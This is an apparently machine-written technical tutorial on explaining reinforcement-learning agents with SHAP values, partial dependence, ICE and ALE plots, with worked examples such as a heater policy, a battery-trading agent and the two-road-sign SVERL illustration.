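# Explaining Reinforcement-Learning Agents with SHAP Values and Partial Dependence Plots

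## Policies, Shapley values and partial dependence

SHAP values and partial dependence plots help explain how a predictive model, such as a neural network that estimates house prices from facts about each house, uses its inputs. A SHAP value measures how far one input moved a single prediction up or down. A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average output changes with the value of one input. Both methods come from work on models that learn from examples with known answers. Researchers have since applied them to reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. They want to find out which of the quantities an agent observes drive its actions, and in what direction.

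### Agents and their policies

At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a single number as a reward, and the environment then moves to a new state. The state consists of numbers called state variables, such as the speed of a vehicle or the temperature of a room. Much of the literature calls them features. The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action.

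A reward can arrive long after the action that earned it, so the agent has to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards from a given moment on. In the notation of Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a delay of ten steps cuts a reward to about a third of its weight.

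The policy, $\pi$, is the rule that turns a state into an action or into a probability for each possible action. Two functions measure how good a policy is. The value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows the policy. The Q-value gives the expected return if the agent first takes a particular action in that state and follows the policy afterwards. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, keeps an estimate of the Q-value for every pair of state and action. After each step it moves the estimate for the latest action a little towards the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the new state. Once the estimates are good, the policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value. An agent can therefore contain several functions of the same state variables, so anyone explaining it has to choose which function's output to explain.

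In a small environment, the Q-values fit into a table. When the variables are continuous or there are too many states to list, a neural network replaces the table. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes the Deep Q-Network, which approximates the Q-values with a neural network, and A3C, which trains a policy and a value function together. Even a small network is hard to interpret. One with eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and four outputs has about 5,000 adjustable numbers. In a linear model, each input's coefficient gives the strength and direction of its effect, which is why *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) counts linear models as interpretable. A neural network mixes its inputs in every layer, so no single weight gives the effect of, say, the vehicle's speed. Training adjusts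 the weights until the return is high, but it doesn't produce an explanation of the agent's choices.

One response is to train only policies that people can read, such as a short decision tree. The other is a post hoc explanation, which is computed after training and leaves the policy unchanged. SHAP and partial dependence are post hoc methods, and in their general form they need no access to the weights, because the analyst only has to feed in states and record the outputs. Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one decision, e.g., why the agent braked at a given moment. A global explanation describes the policy as a whole, e.g., whether the agent generally brakes harder at higher speeds. SHAP values are local and a partial dependence plot is global, although Palar and colleagues observe that averaging many local explanations can yield a global one.

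People may not understand the behaviour a rule produces even when the rule itself is fully readable. Palar and colleagues give the example of the Lorenz system, a few short equations whose solutions are too intricate to grasp intuitively. The same caution seems to apply to agents, since each action changes the states in which the agent must act next.

### The Shapley value

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls it "a central solution concept in cooperative game theory". When several players produce something together, the Shapley value gives each player's fair share of the result.

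A coalitional game consists of a set of players $F$ and a characteristic function $v$, which assigns a payoff to every coalition, i.e., to every subset of the players. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr)$$

The difference at the end of the formula is player $i$'s marginal contribution to coalition $C$, which is the payoff with the player minus the payoff without. If the players entered a room one at a time in random order, the fraction would be the probability that exactly the members of $C$ are already inside when player $i$ comes in. The Shapley value is thus the average of player $i$'s marginal contributions over all possible orders of entry. Shapley (1967) describes it in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* as a player's "expected marginal worth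 to a coalition formed at random".

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the formula with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B hold 49 seats each and party C holds 2, every member votes with the party, and a motion needs a simple majority. A coalition's payoff is 1 if it can pass the motion and 0 if it cannot. No party can pass it alone, but any two can, since even the smallest pair holds 51 seats. So in every order of entry, the second party to join turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each party comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third, and C has the same voting power as A or B despite its 2 seats.

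Why this average and not some other? The usual justification is a set of four axioms, which only the Shapley value satisfies together:

- Efficiency: the values of all players add up to $v(F) - v(\emptyset)$, the payoff of the full coalition minus the payoff of the empty one.
- Linearity: if a new game is a weighted sum of two games, each player's value in it is the same weighted sum of the player's values in the two games.
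- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them get the same value.
- Nullity: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.

Beechey and colleagues mistakenly describe nullity as a consequence of efficiency, linearity and symmetry. Dividing the total equally among all players satisfies those three properties but gives a share even to a player who never contributes anything. Nullity rules this out. For explanations, it is arguably the most important of the four, because it guarantees that an input with no influence on the payoffs receives no credit. An input that does have influence can still have a Shapley value of zero if the amounts by which it raises the payoff of some coalitions and lowers that of others cancel out.

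### From players to model inputs

To apply this to a model $f$, we start with one input $x$, such as a state in which the agent acted. The players are the values of the individual variables in $x$. The payoff of the full coalition is the model's output, $f(x)$. The payoff of a smaller coalition is the output the model would give if only the variables in that coalition were known, and the payoff of the empty coalition is the output with no variables known. By efficiency, the empty coalition's payoff and the Shapley values of all the variables add up to $f(x)$.

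Several researchers had already based explanations on Shapley values when Lundberg and Lee (2017) named the approach SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that six existing methods all explain an output as a base value plus one number, called an attribution, for each input. They also proved that, for a given way of handling missing inputs, only Shapley values give explanations of this form with three properties. Local accuracy means that the base value and the attributions add up to the model's output. Missingness means that an absent input has an attribution of zero. Consistency means that an input's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes as much or more in every combination with the others.

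Calculating Shapley values requires the policy's output when only the variables in a coalition are known, but a policy network with eight inputs cannot produce an output if three are missing. One could train a separate model for every subset of variables, as an older method called Shapley regression values requires, but ten variables have 1,024 subsets. Beechey and colleagues also object that a policy retrained on fewer variables solves a different problem and may reveal little about how the original agent would act. In practice, analysts therefore keep the trained model, replace the missing inputs with stand-in values, and average the output over many such values. There are two main ways to do this.

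The marginal treatment draws the missing values without regard to the known ones:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_C, X_{\bar C})\bigr]$$

In this expression $x_C$ stands for the known values and $X_{\bar C}$ for random values of all the remaining variables, which come from their overall distribution. The conditional treatment draws only values that occur together with the known ones:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_C = x_C\bigr]$$

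Suppose an agent controls a heater and observes the indoor and outdoor temperatures. It is 18 degrees indoors, and the analyst treats the outdoor temperature as missing. The marginal treatment replaces it with outdoor temperatures from the whole record, including summer days. The conditional treatment uses only outdoor temperatures recorded when it was 18 degrees indoors. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two definitions agree only when the variables are independent; otherwise the choice between them can change the explanation. They also list a cruder option, which replaces each missing variable with one fixed reference value, such as its average or zero.

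### KernelSHAP

Calculating a Shapley value exactly requires evaluating every coalition. The number of coalitions doubles with each additional variable, so fifteen variables give 32,768. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed for any model, avoids this by turning the calculation into a regression. It starts from the state to be explained and background data, a sample of other states that supplies the stand-in values.

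The procedure first draws a random sample of coalitions, each a list of ones and zeros that marks every variable as known or missing. For each coalition, the program builds one composite state from each background state. The known variables keep their values from the state being explained, and the missing ones take theirs from the background state. The program runs the model on each composite and averages the outputs to estimate $v(C)$. This is the marginal treatment, because the program picks background states without looking at the known values. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values through the conditional expectation and arrive at the marginal version by assuming that the inputs are independent.

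What remains is to fit an additive model to these averages:

$$u(C) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in C} \beta_i$$

The fit minimises the squared differences between $u(C)$ and $v(C)$, and each coalition counts with the weight

$$\mu(C) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)}$$

where $n$ is the number of variables. This weighting is the "kernel" in the method's name. LIME, an earlier method, also explains a single prediction by fitting a weighted linear model, but its weights rest on rules of thumb, and its coefficients are in general not Shapley values. With the Shapley kernel they are: if every coalition enters the regression, then, as *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) sets out, the best-fitting $\beta_i$ is exactly the Shapley value of variable $i$.

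The weights are very uneven. With ten variables, a coalition of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014. Loosely speaking, very small and very large coalitions are the informative ones, because they show what a variable does almost on its own or when almost everything else is known. The formula gives the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, so in practice the program treats them as constraints: $\beta_0$ must equal the average output over the background data, and all the coefficients must add up to the model's actual output.

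The heater is a convenient example because its two variables form only four coalitions, so no sampling is necessary. Suppose the policy sets the power, in per cent, to 100 − 3 × (indoor temperature) − (outdoor temperature). The background data average 20 degrees indoors and 8 outdoors. In the state to explain, it is 18 degrees indoors and 5 outdoors, so the policy sets the power to 41 per cent.

| Known variables | Average power (%) |
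|---|---|
| none | 32 |
| indoor temperature | 38 |
| outdoor temperature | 35 |
| both | 41 |

The regression gives a base value of 32, a SHAP value of +6 for the indoor temperature and a SHAP value of +3 for the outdoor temperature, which add up to 41. In a linear policy, each SHAP value is the variable's coefficient times its difference from the background average. For the indoor temperature, the coefficient is −3 and the difference is −2 degrees, which gives +6. A SHAP value is therefore always relative to the background data. If the background states had averaged 16 degrees indoors, the same policy in the same state would have given the indoor temperature a SHAP value of −6.

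With more variables, sampling introduces error. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on the software package of the same name, the estimates converge on the true Shapley values as the sample of coalitions grows, and they showed no bias in tests even with a fairly modest number of coalitions. Pairing each sampled coalition with its complement, in which the known and missing variables are swapped, considerably reduces the variance of the estimates. Most of the computation goes into running the model. With 1,000 coalitions and 100 background states, explaining one decision requires running it on 100,000 composite states.

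### Partial dependence, ICE curves and accumulated local effects

Partial dependence has a separate origin in statistics. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced it alongside a method for combining many small decision trees into one accurate model, which nobody could read as a single tree. A graph can show a function of one or two variables, but hardly a function of ten. Friedman's solution was to plot the output against one variable and average over the rest. For variable $j$ the partial dependence function is

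$$\bar f_j(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x, X_{-j})\bigr]$$

where $X_{-j}$ stands for all the variables except $j$, with their overall distribution. The estimate from $N$ observed states is

$$\hat f_j(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x, x_{i,-j})$$

To compute a point on the partial dependence curve, we set one variable to the same value in every observed state, e.g., 18 degrees for the indoor temperature, and leave the other variables as observed. We then run the model on all of these altered states and average the outputs. We repeat this with a different value for each further point. For the heater policy, the result is a straight line that falls by three percentage points per degree and passes through 38 per cent at 18 degrees. This matches the 38 in the table above because a point on the partial dependence curve is the marginal payoff of a coalition with a single known variable.

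The procedure uses only the model's outputs, and *Greedy Function Approximation* recommends it for any "black box" method, including neural networks. The paper adds that the curve is a useful summary if the effect of the chosen variable does not depend too strongly on the values of the others, a condition that later users have sometimes overlooked. The curve describes the effect completely if the variable's contribution is added to, or multiplied by, that of the other variables.

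In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) showed that a partial dependence curve can hide a variable's effect when that effect depends on another variable. They simulated 1,000 observations in which one variable raised the outcome with a slope of 5 when another variable was positive, and lowered it with the same slope when the other was negative. They fitted a model to the data, and its partial dependence curve was almost flat, as if the variable hardly mattered. They proposed plotting individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which are computed the same way but for one observation at a time, without averaging. A plot of all 1,000 curves showed one group of lines rising and another falling. The partial dependence curve is the mean of the ICE curves, so plotting both requires no further runs of the model. If the ICE curves all have the same shape and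 differ only in height, the variable's effect does not depend on the others.

Accumulated local effects address a different weakness. Writing 18 degrees into every observed state can create combinations that never occur, and the model's output for these may be meaningless. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed to work with small changes instead:

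$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(x) = \int_{z_0}^{x} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f(X)}{\partial x_j} \,\Big|\, X_j = z\right] dz - \text{constant}$$

In practice, one divides the range of the variable into short intervals. For the states in each interval, one moves the variable from the lower edge to the upper edge, holding the other variables fixed, and averages the change in output. Adding up these average changes from left to right gives the curve, and the constant shifts it so that its mean is zero. Each state moves only within its own interval, so it stays close to values that occurred. Taking differences also keeps out the effects of other variables correlated with the chosen one. The more obvious repair, averaging the output itself over the states near each value, would include those effects. The method also needs less computation than partial dependence, since it takes two runs of the model per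 state for the whole curve rather than one per state for every point.

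## Computing the two explanations for a policy

Unlike a model that predicts house prices, a policy doesn't come with a table of data, so the analyst has to make one. This is usually done by recording rollouts, i.e., runs of the trained agent in its environment, and saving the state and action at every step. SHAP uses this record for both the states to explain and the background data. Partial dependence uses the recorded states too, overwriting one variable in each. The analyst then chooses which output to explain, runs the policy on the altered states and plots the results.

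### Recording states and choosing a background

Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, followed this procedure for six simulated control tasks, one with a lunar lander and five with robots that swim, hop or run. They ran each agent for ten episodes, which gave 10,000 states for each robot and about 1,700 for the lander. To save computation, they reduced this set of states either by random sampling or by clustering, which groups similar states and keeps the centre of each group. A centre is an average, so it may not be a state the agent was ever in. They then explained 1,000 states from other episodes and tested how small the background could be without degrading the SHAP values.

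The recorded states should come from the finished agent. The *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Tutorial* for ASSUME, a software framework for simulating electricity markets, instead takes them from the replay buffer, the store of past experience on which the agent trains. Its agent runs a power plant, observes 38 variables (mostly forecasts and past prices) and sets two bid prices. The tutorial uses 85 per cent of the states as background and explains the agent's bids in the rest. But the agent acted at random in three of the 15 training episodes and was still learning in the others, so the base value is an average over many states that the finished agent might never reach. This is harmless in a demonstration, but to explain how the trained agent bids, one should record new rollouts with random exploration switched off.

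SHAP values also depend on which situations the background covers. Suppose a driving agent brakes early on a wet road. If the background covers all journeys, the wetness of the road may receive a large SHAP value. If it covers only journeys in the rain, every stand-in value for wetness equals the actual one, so the SHAP value is zero. Both values are correct, because the first background is used to explain why the agent braked earlier than usual, and the second to explain why it braked earlier than it usually does in the rain.

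### Choosing the output

Both methods need a single-number output that still makes sense after averaging. If the action is an amount, such as engine thrust, the analyst can explain the action itself. A policy with random continuous actions usually outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, and the mean is then the natural choice to explain.

An agent with several motors has a separate set of SHAP values for each motor. The four-legged robot that Engelhardt and colleagues tested has 27 variables and eight motors, so a single state yields 216 SHAP values. To rank the variables overall, they take each variable's mean absolute SHAP value for each motor, divide it by the standard deviation of that motor's action, and average the results over the motors. Without the division, the motor with the widest range would dominate the average. The average can still hide large differences between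 motors. In the swimming robot, for example, one velocity of the front tip has the largest effect of any variable on the first rotor and almost none on the second.

For an agent that chooses from a list, there are two ways to define a coalition's payoff. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, give both:

$$v(C) = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s') \qquad\text{or}\qquad v(C) = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s')$$

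Here $p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)$ is the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ is in state $s'$, given the known values $s_C$, so this is the conditional treatment. The first formula averages the action itself, and the second averages the probability of one particular action $a$. If there are only two actions, coded as −1 and +1, the choice of formula hardly matters. The average action is twice the probability of the action coded +1, minus one, so the SHAP values from the first formula are exactly twice those from the second when $a$ is that action. A positive value means that the feature raises the probability of the action coded +1.

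With three or more actions, the first formula can produce meaningless averages. In LunarLander, a standard test environment, action 0 does nothing, 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. Suppose the agent fires the left engine in half of the states that share the known values and the right engine in the other half. The average is 2, the number of the main engine, which the agent doesn't fire in any of these states. If it does nothing in half of them and fires the left engine in the rest, the average is 0.5, which isn't an action. Renumbering the engines would also change the SHAP values, even though the agent would behave the same way.

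Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) had the same difficulty in *ReShap* when they fitted a linear regression to action numbers to imitate a policy. They call the approach "ill-posed", and their imitation's return fell to essentially zero in an Atari game with 18 actions. Averaging action numbers is fine if they represent ordered amounts, such as five price levels from cheap to expensive.

Explaining the probability that the agent takes a given action avoids the problem. If the agent always takes the same action in a given state, the probability is 1 for that action and 0 for the others, and an action's average probability is the share of states in which the agent takes it. The analyst gets one set of SHAP values, or one partial dependence curve, for each action. Since the probabilities add up to 1 in every state, the linearity axiom implies that a variable's SHAP values for all the actions add up to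 zero, so a variable that makes selling more likely must make at least one other action less likely. The drawback is that probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, so an agent that almost sold can have the same zero probability of selling as one that came nowhere near it.

Q-values do not flatten out like this, and a Deep Q-Network provides them directly. *SafeRL-Lite* (Mishra, Vi and colleagues, 2025) fixes one action and explains its Q-value. But a Q-value measures the agent's expected return, and a variable can raise the expected return of every action at once. For an agent that trades electricity from a battery, a fuller battery is worth more whether the agent sells now or later. The charge would get a large SHAP value even if it never affected the decision. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) raise this objection in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* and show that a variable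 can have non-zero Shapley values for a Q-value even when the same action is best in every state.

A partial remedy is to explain the difference between two Q-values, e.g., the Q-value of selling minus the Q-value of holding. By linearity, the SHAP values of the difference are the differences of the SHAP values, so any effect that is equal for both Q-values cancels. The remedy is only partial because a variable can change the size of the difference without ever changing its sign, in which case it doesn't affect which of the two actions the agent prefers. Beechey and colleagues also explain the return the agent later collects, which is a different question from why it acted as it did.

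### What the SHAP plots show

One thousand states with 38 variables produce 38,000 SHAP values for each output, too many to read as a list. The most common display is the summary plot, which the SHAP package calls a beeswarm plot. Each variable has a row, and each state appears as one dot in every row. A dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the variable was high (red) or low (blue) in that state. If the red dots lie on the right and the blue ones on the left, high values of the variable raise the output. In ASSUME's tutorial, higher price forecasts raise the agent's bid for the power that the plant must always produce and lower its bid for the power it can adjust.

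According to *beeswarm plot*, a page of the SHAP package's documentation, the plot's rows appear in order of mean absolute SHAP value. This order favours variables with a moderate effect in many states over those with a large effect in a few. In the documentation's example, a model of who earns more than $50,000 a year, age has the largest average effect, but capital gains have the largest effect on any one person's prediction. This seems a real concern for agents, because a variable that matters only in emergencies may rank near the bottom. Sorting by the largest absolute value instead moves it towards the top.

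A SHAP importance plot always ranks some variable first, even if none has much effect. After 15 training episodes, the agent in ASSUME's tutorial had learned little and all its SHAP values were very small, yet the plot still ranks the price forecast for seven hours ahead first. In a more extreme case, one of Qian and colleagues' agents for the game Ms. Pac-Man took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states. Their bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values still has an entry for each of its 16 variables, and readers can tell that the values are negligible only from the scale of the axis.

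A dependence plot shows one variable in more detail. Each dot is again a state, with the variable's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. If dots at the same horizontal position have different heights, the same value had different effects in different states, so the variable interacts with others. SHAP's *scatter plot* notes that without interactions the dots would follow the partial dependence line exactly. (The line has to be shifted so that its average is zero.) Colouring the dots by a second variable can show where an interaction comes from. If the upper dots at a given speed are all red and the lower ones all blue, the effect of speed depends on the second variable.

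Because an agent acts in sequence, one can also plot the SHAP values over an episode, as in the RL-SHAP diagram for driving agents. Such plots are easy to misread, because a jump in a variable's SHAP value can reflect a jump in the action rather than a change in the variable's importance. The SHAP values have to add up to the action minus its average, so when the action jumps, some of them must jump too. Engelhardt and colleagues plotted about two strokes of the swimming robot, and the SHAP value of one velocity for the first rotor fell steeply around step 10 and rose steeply around step 25, at the same moments as the rotor's action jumped. The velocity made a large contribution throughout, always with the same sign as the action.

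A plot over training episodes is different because the policy changes from one episode to the next. Mishra and colleagues made one for CartPole, a task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They report that variable 0, which they label as the pole angle, became dominant as training went on. In the standard version of CartPole, however, variable 0 is the cart position and variable 2 is the pole angle. Unless their software reorders the variables, the plot shows that the cart position became dominant. Their separate table, which lists variables by name, ranks the pole angle first with 0.416 and the cart position last with 0.065. SHAP does not detect wrong labels, and a result that agrees with physical intuition gives little reason to check them.

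### Agents that see images

An agent for an Atari game typically receives the last four frames of the screen at 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Computing exact Shapley values for that many inputs is infeasible, since the number of coalitions has about 8,500 digits. Sampling reduces the computation, but a single pixel still isn't a useful unit of explanation.

Qian and Zhao therefore explain a later stage of the policy. They calculate SHAP values for 16 numbers, which the first layers of the network produce by compressing the four frames. These numbers have no names, however. In *ReShap*, one explanation of a move in Ms. Pac-Man begins with variable 13 being above 0.81, and nobody can say what that corresponds to on the screen. Qian and colleagues list this loss of meaning as a limitation. In LunarLander, where the variables are physical quantities, the same method produces statements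 about the speed of descent. The SHAP values also don't explain how the agent turns pixels into the 16 numbers, because they cover only the part of the network after that step.

The alternative is to keep the pixels and group them. Captum, an explanation library for neural networks, includes *Shapley Value Sampling*, which accepts a mask that assigns pixels to segments and then adds or removes each segment as a whole. A segment corresponds to a place on the screen, but different objects pass through that place during a game, so averaging a fixed segment's SHAP values over an episode mixes their effects.

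### A battery with two variables

A small example shows how the two methods are related. An agent controls a battery and observes the electricity price (high or low) and the charge (full or low). It sells if the price is high and the battery is full, and otherwise holds. All four states are equally common, so the variables are independent and the marginal and conditional treatments give the same results. The output to explain is the probability of selling.

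Take the state in which the price is high and the battery is full. With no variables known, the payoff is 0.25, because the agent sells in one state out of four. With only the price known, it is 0.5, since the battery is full in half of the states with a high price. With only the charge known, it is also 0.5, and with both known it is 1. The price is equally likely to enter first or second, so its SHAP value is

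$$\phi_{\text{price}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 - 0.25) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) = 0.375$$

The charge gets the same by symmetry, and 0.25 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1. The same calculation for the other states gives:

| Price | Charge | Action | SHAP value of price | SHAP value of charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | full | sell | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| high | low | hold | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| low | full | hold | −0.375 | +0.125 |
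| low | low | hold | −0.125 | −0.125 |

In the second row, the price has a positive SHAP value although the agent does not sell, because a high price makes a sale more likely than average. The low charge more than cancels that increase. In the last row, either variable alone would have prevented the sale, so they share the drop from 0.25 to 0 equally.

To compute partial dependence, we set the price to low in all four states and average the output, which gives 0. Setting it to high gives 0.5. This increase correctly shows that a high price favours selling. The ICE curve for a full battery rises from 0 to 1, and the one for a low battery stays at 0. The partial dependence curve is their average, so the value of 0.5 does not mean that the agent sells half the time in any particular state.

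As with the heater, the partial dependence value is the payoff with a single variable known, here 0.5 for the price. In the formula above, it appears in the first difference, 0.5 − 0.25, where the price enters before the charge. The second difference, where the charge is already known, requires the payoff of both variables together, which the curve for the price does not contain. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (2026) defines partial dependence for any subset of the inputs, and under the marginal treatment it equals the payoff of that subset. A marginal SHAP value is therefore a weighted sum of differences between partial dependence values, and the usual one-variable curve supplies only the term in which the variable enters first. With $n$ variables, that term has a weight of $1/n$, which is a half in the battery example and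 a tenth with ten variables.

The SHAP dependence plot for the price would have two dots at "high", at 0.375 and 0.125. Their average is 0.25, which is the partial dependence value of 0.5 minus the base value of 0.25. At "low" the average is −0.25, which is the partial dependence value of 0 minus the same base value. If the variables are independent, the SHAP values at each value of a variable always average to this difference, because averaging over the other variables turns every marginal contribution into it. The dots at the same price differ in height because the price interacts with the charge, an effect that partial dependence averages out.

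### Partial dependence on a table of Q-values

Explainable-RL, a Python package for agents that learn pricing policies from business data, makes partial dependence plots by directly averaging the table that stores the agent's Q-values. It divides every variable into bins, and the table has a cell for each combination of bins and action. *Source code for explainable_rl.explainability.pdp* shows that the program takes one variable at a time. For each of that variable's bins, it averages the Q-value of every action over all the bins of the other variables, then plots the action with the highest average.

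The agent works in a different order. According to Explainable-RL's *Source code for explainable_rl.agents.td*, when it is not exploring at random it compares the Q-values within its current state and takes the best action there. Picking an action after averaging can give a different result, as three states with the same price show:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
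| Q-value of "hold" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q-value of "sell" | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

The plotted action for this price is "sell", because 2 is more than 1, but the agent holds in two of the three states. The large advantage of selling in one state outweighs its small disadvantages in the other two, whereas the policy depends only on which Q-value is higher in each state. The partial dependence of the probability of selling would be one third, which describes the behaviour correctly.

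The average also gives every cell the same weight, however rarely the agent visits it. If state 3 came up in one visit out of a hundred, the agent would hold 99 per cent of the time, but the plot would still show "sell". Weighting by visits would fix this case by lowering the average for selling to 0.06, but it would not help if the three states were equally common.

Cells that the agent has never visited also distort the average. Explainable-RL's *Source code for explainable_rl.foundation.agent* fills the table with zeros before training, and any cell that receives no update is averaged in as a zero. Suppose ten states share a price and holding is worth 1 in each. The agent has tried selling in only one of them, where it is worth 5. The average for selling is 0.5, so the plot shows "hold", although there is no evidence about selling in the other nine states. If all returns are negative,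 as when the agent minimises costs, an action that the agent has never tried can instead look like the best one.

This is why the package draws two bars behind the curve for each bin of the variable. The "total" bar shows the number of samples in the bin, and the "greedy" bar shows the number in which the agent took the plotted action. If the agent had visited the three states in the table 100 times each and always taken its best action, the bars would be 300 and 100, so a reader would see that the plotted action accounts for only a third of the samples. The curve itself is not corrected for this. The package also calculates the standard deviation of the plotted action's Q-value across the other variables, about 2.8 for "sell" in the table, but the plotting function leaves it out.

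The curve shows which action has the highest average Q-value for someone who can see only this one variable, if all combinations of the others are equally common. A shop manager looking for a rule of thumb might want that, but it doesn't describe what the agent does.

### Available software

In most cases the general SHAP package is enough. ASSUME's tutorial wraps the policy network in a short function that takes states and returns actions, then passes that function and the background data to the package's KernelSHAP routine. Captum instead estimates Shapley values by adding features in randomly sampled orders, and uses a baseline input in place of the background data.

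Packages made for agents save some of this work but cover fewer cases. SafeRL-Lite combines SHAP values with a layer that blocks unsafe actions, but it handles only Deep Q-Networks, and Mishra and colleagues leave continuous actions to future work. Explainable-RL handles only tables. Its *explainable_rl.explainability package* lists a SHAP routine that can check whether the agent ever visited a given cell and whether the state is an outlier. The partial dependence routine has no such checks, so the reader has to look at the bars. *XRL-Bench* (2024) provides environments, explanation methods and evaluation measures in one package, so that researchers can compare methods on the same agents. It accepts both tables and images and includes its own SHAP method, TabularSHAP, which its developers have also used in online games.

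## What is being explained: action, return or predicted return

These packages compute attributions for any function the analyst passes to them, and an agent contains several such functions. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues worked out what Shapley values mean for each, in an analysis called SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning). In the extended 2025 version, they separate three questions: why the agent takes this action, how the values it observes affect the return it goes on to collect, and why someone would predict a high or low return from this state. All three use the same players and Shapley formula and differ only in the payoff.

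### Three payoffs

In the action game, the payoff of a coalition $C$ is the one already familiar from Qian and Zhao, the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ when it knows only the variables in $C$:

$$v_{\text{action}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(S, a) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr]$$

Here $S$ is a random state drawn from the steady-state distribution, which gives how often the agent is in each state when it follows its policy. The expression therefore averages the agent's behavior over the states that match the known values. For continuous actions, the mean action replaces the probability.

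Any rule for how an agent acts without some of its variables is an assumption. Beechey and colleagues support their rule by proving that, of all policies that use only the variables in $C$, theirs has the smallest average squared difference from the original action probabilities. The remaining difference measures how much the agent's behavior depends on the missing variables. It doesn't predict what would happen if a sensor failed, because a network that receives a zero or a frozen reading may react quite differently.

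In the return game, the payoff is the return that the agent actually obtains from state $s$ when it has to act on partial information there:

$$v_{\text{return}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\bigl[G_t \mid S_t = s\bigr]$$

The policy $\mu$ uses the action game's probabilities for $C$ whenever the agent is in state $s$ and follows the original policy $\pi$ in every other state.

The prediction game starts from $\hat v$, an estimate of the value function. It may come from the agent's own value network or from an outside observer:

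$$v_{\text{prediction}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat v(S) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr]$$

The return game and the prediction game are easy to confuse because both concern return. In the return game, the agent lacks information and may act worse as a result, while in the prediction game only the forecaster lacks information and the agent acts as usual.

### Two road signs

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a vehicle that reads road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows a distance of 10 miles, and the vehicle turns right. At the second, the sign points left and shows 2 miles, and the vehicle turns left and reaches its destination. The vehicle loses 1 point for each turn and earns 10 for arriving. Rewards are not discounted, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. A left turn at the first junction would have led to the destination by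 an equally long route. A right turn at the second would have taken the vehicle off the map and ended the episode. The vehicle makes half of its decisions at each junction, so both states have a steady-state probability of 0.5.

| State | Payoff | Nothing known | Direction known | Distance known | Both known | Attribution to each variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, 10 miles | probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 |
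| right, 10 miles | return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| right, 10 miles | predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | −0.25 |
| left, 2 miles | probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 |
| left, 2 miles | return | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 | +2.5 |
| left, 2 miles | predicted return | 8.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, knowing either variable is enough to identify the state, which raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1. Whichever variable enters first gets the whole increase, so each gets 0.25 on average. Neither affects the return, because both turns lead to the same return. But both lower the predicted return. A forecaster who doesn't know which junction the vehicle has reached expects 8.5, and one who learns that it still has 10 miles to go expects 8.

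At the second junction, a vehicle with no information would guess. Half the time it would arrive and collect 9, and half the time it would leave the map and receive −1, for an average of 4. Having either variable raises the average to 9, so the two variables share the 5-point gain equally.

The same sign at the first junction thus determines the turn, makes no difference to the return and lowers the predicted return. An attribution of −0.25 is hard to interpret unless the analyst specifies which game it comes from. The action and prediction games also use different units, and their numbers match only by coincidence. A value of 0.25 is a change in probability in the action game and a quarter of a point in the prediction game.

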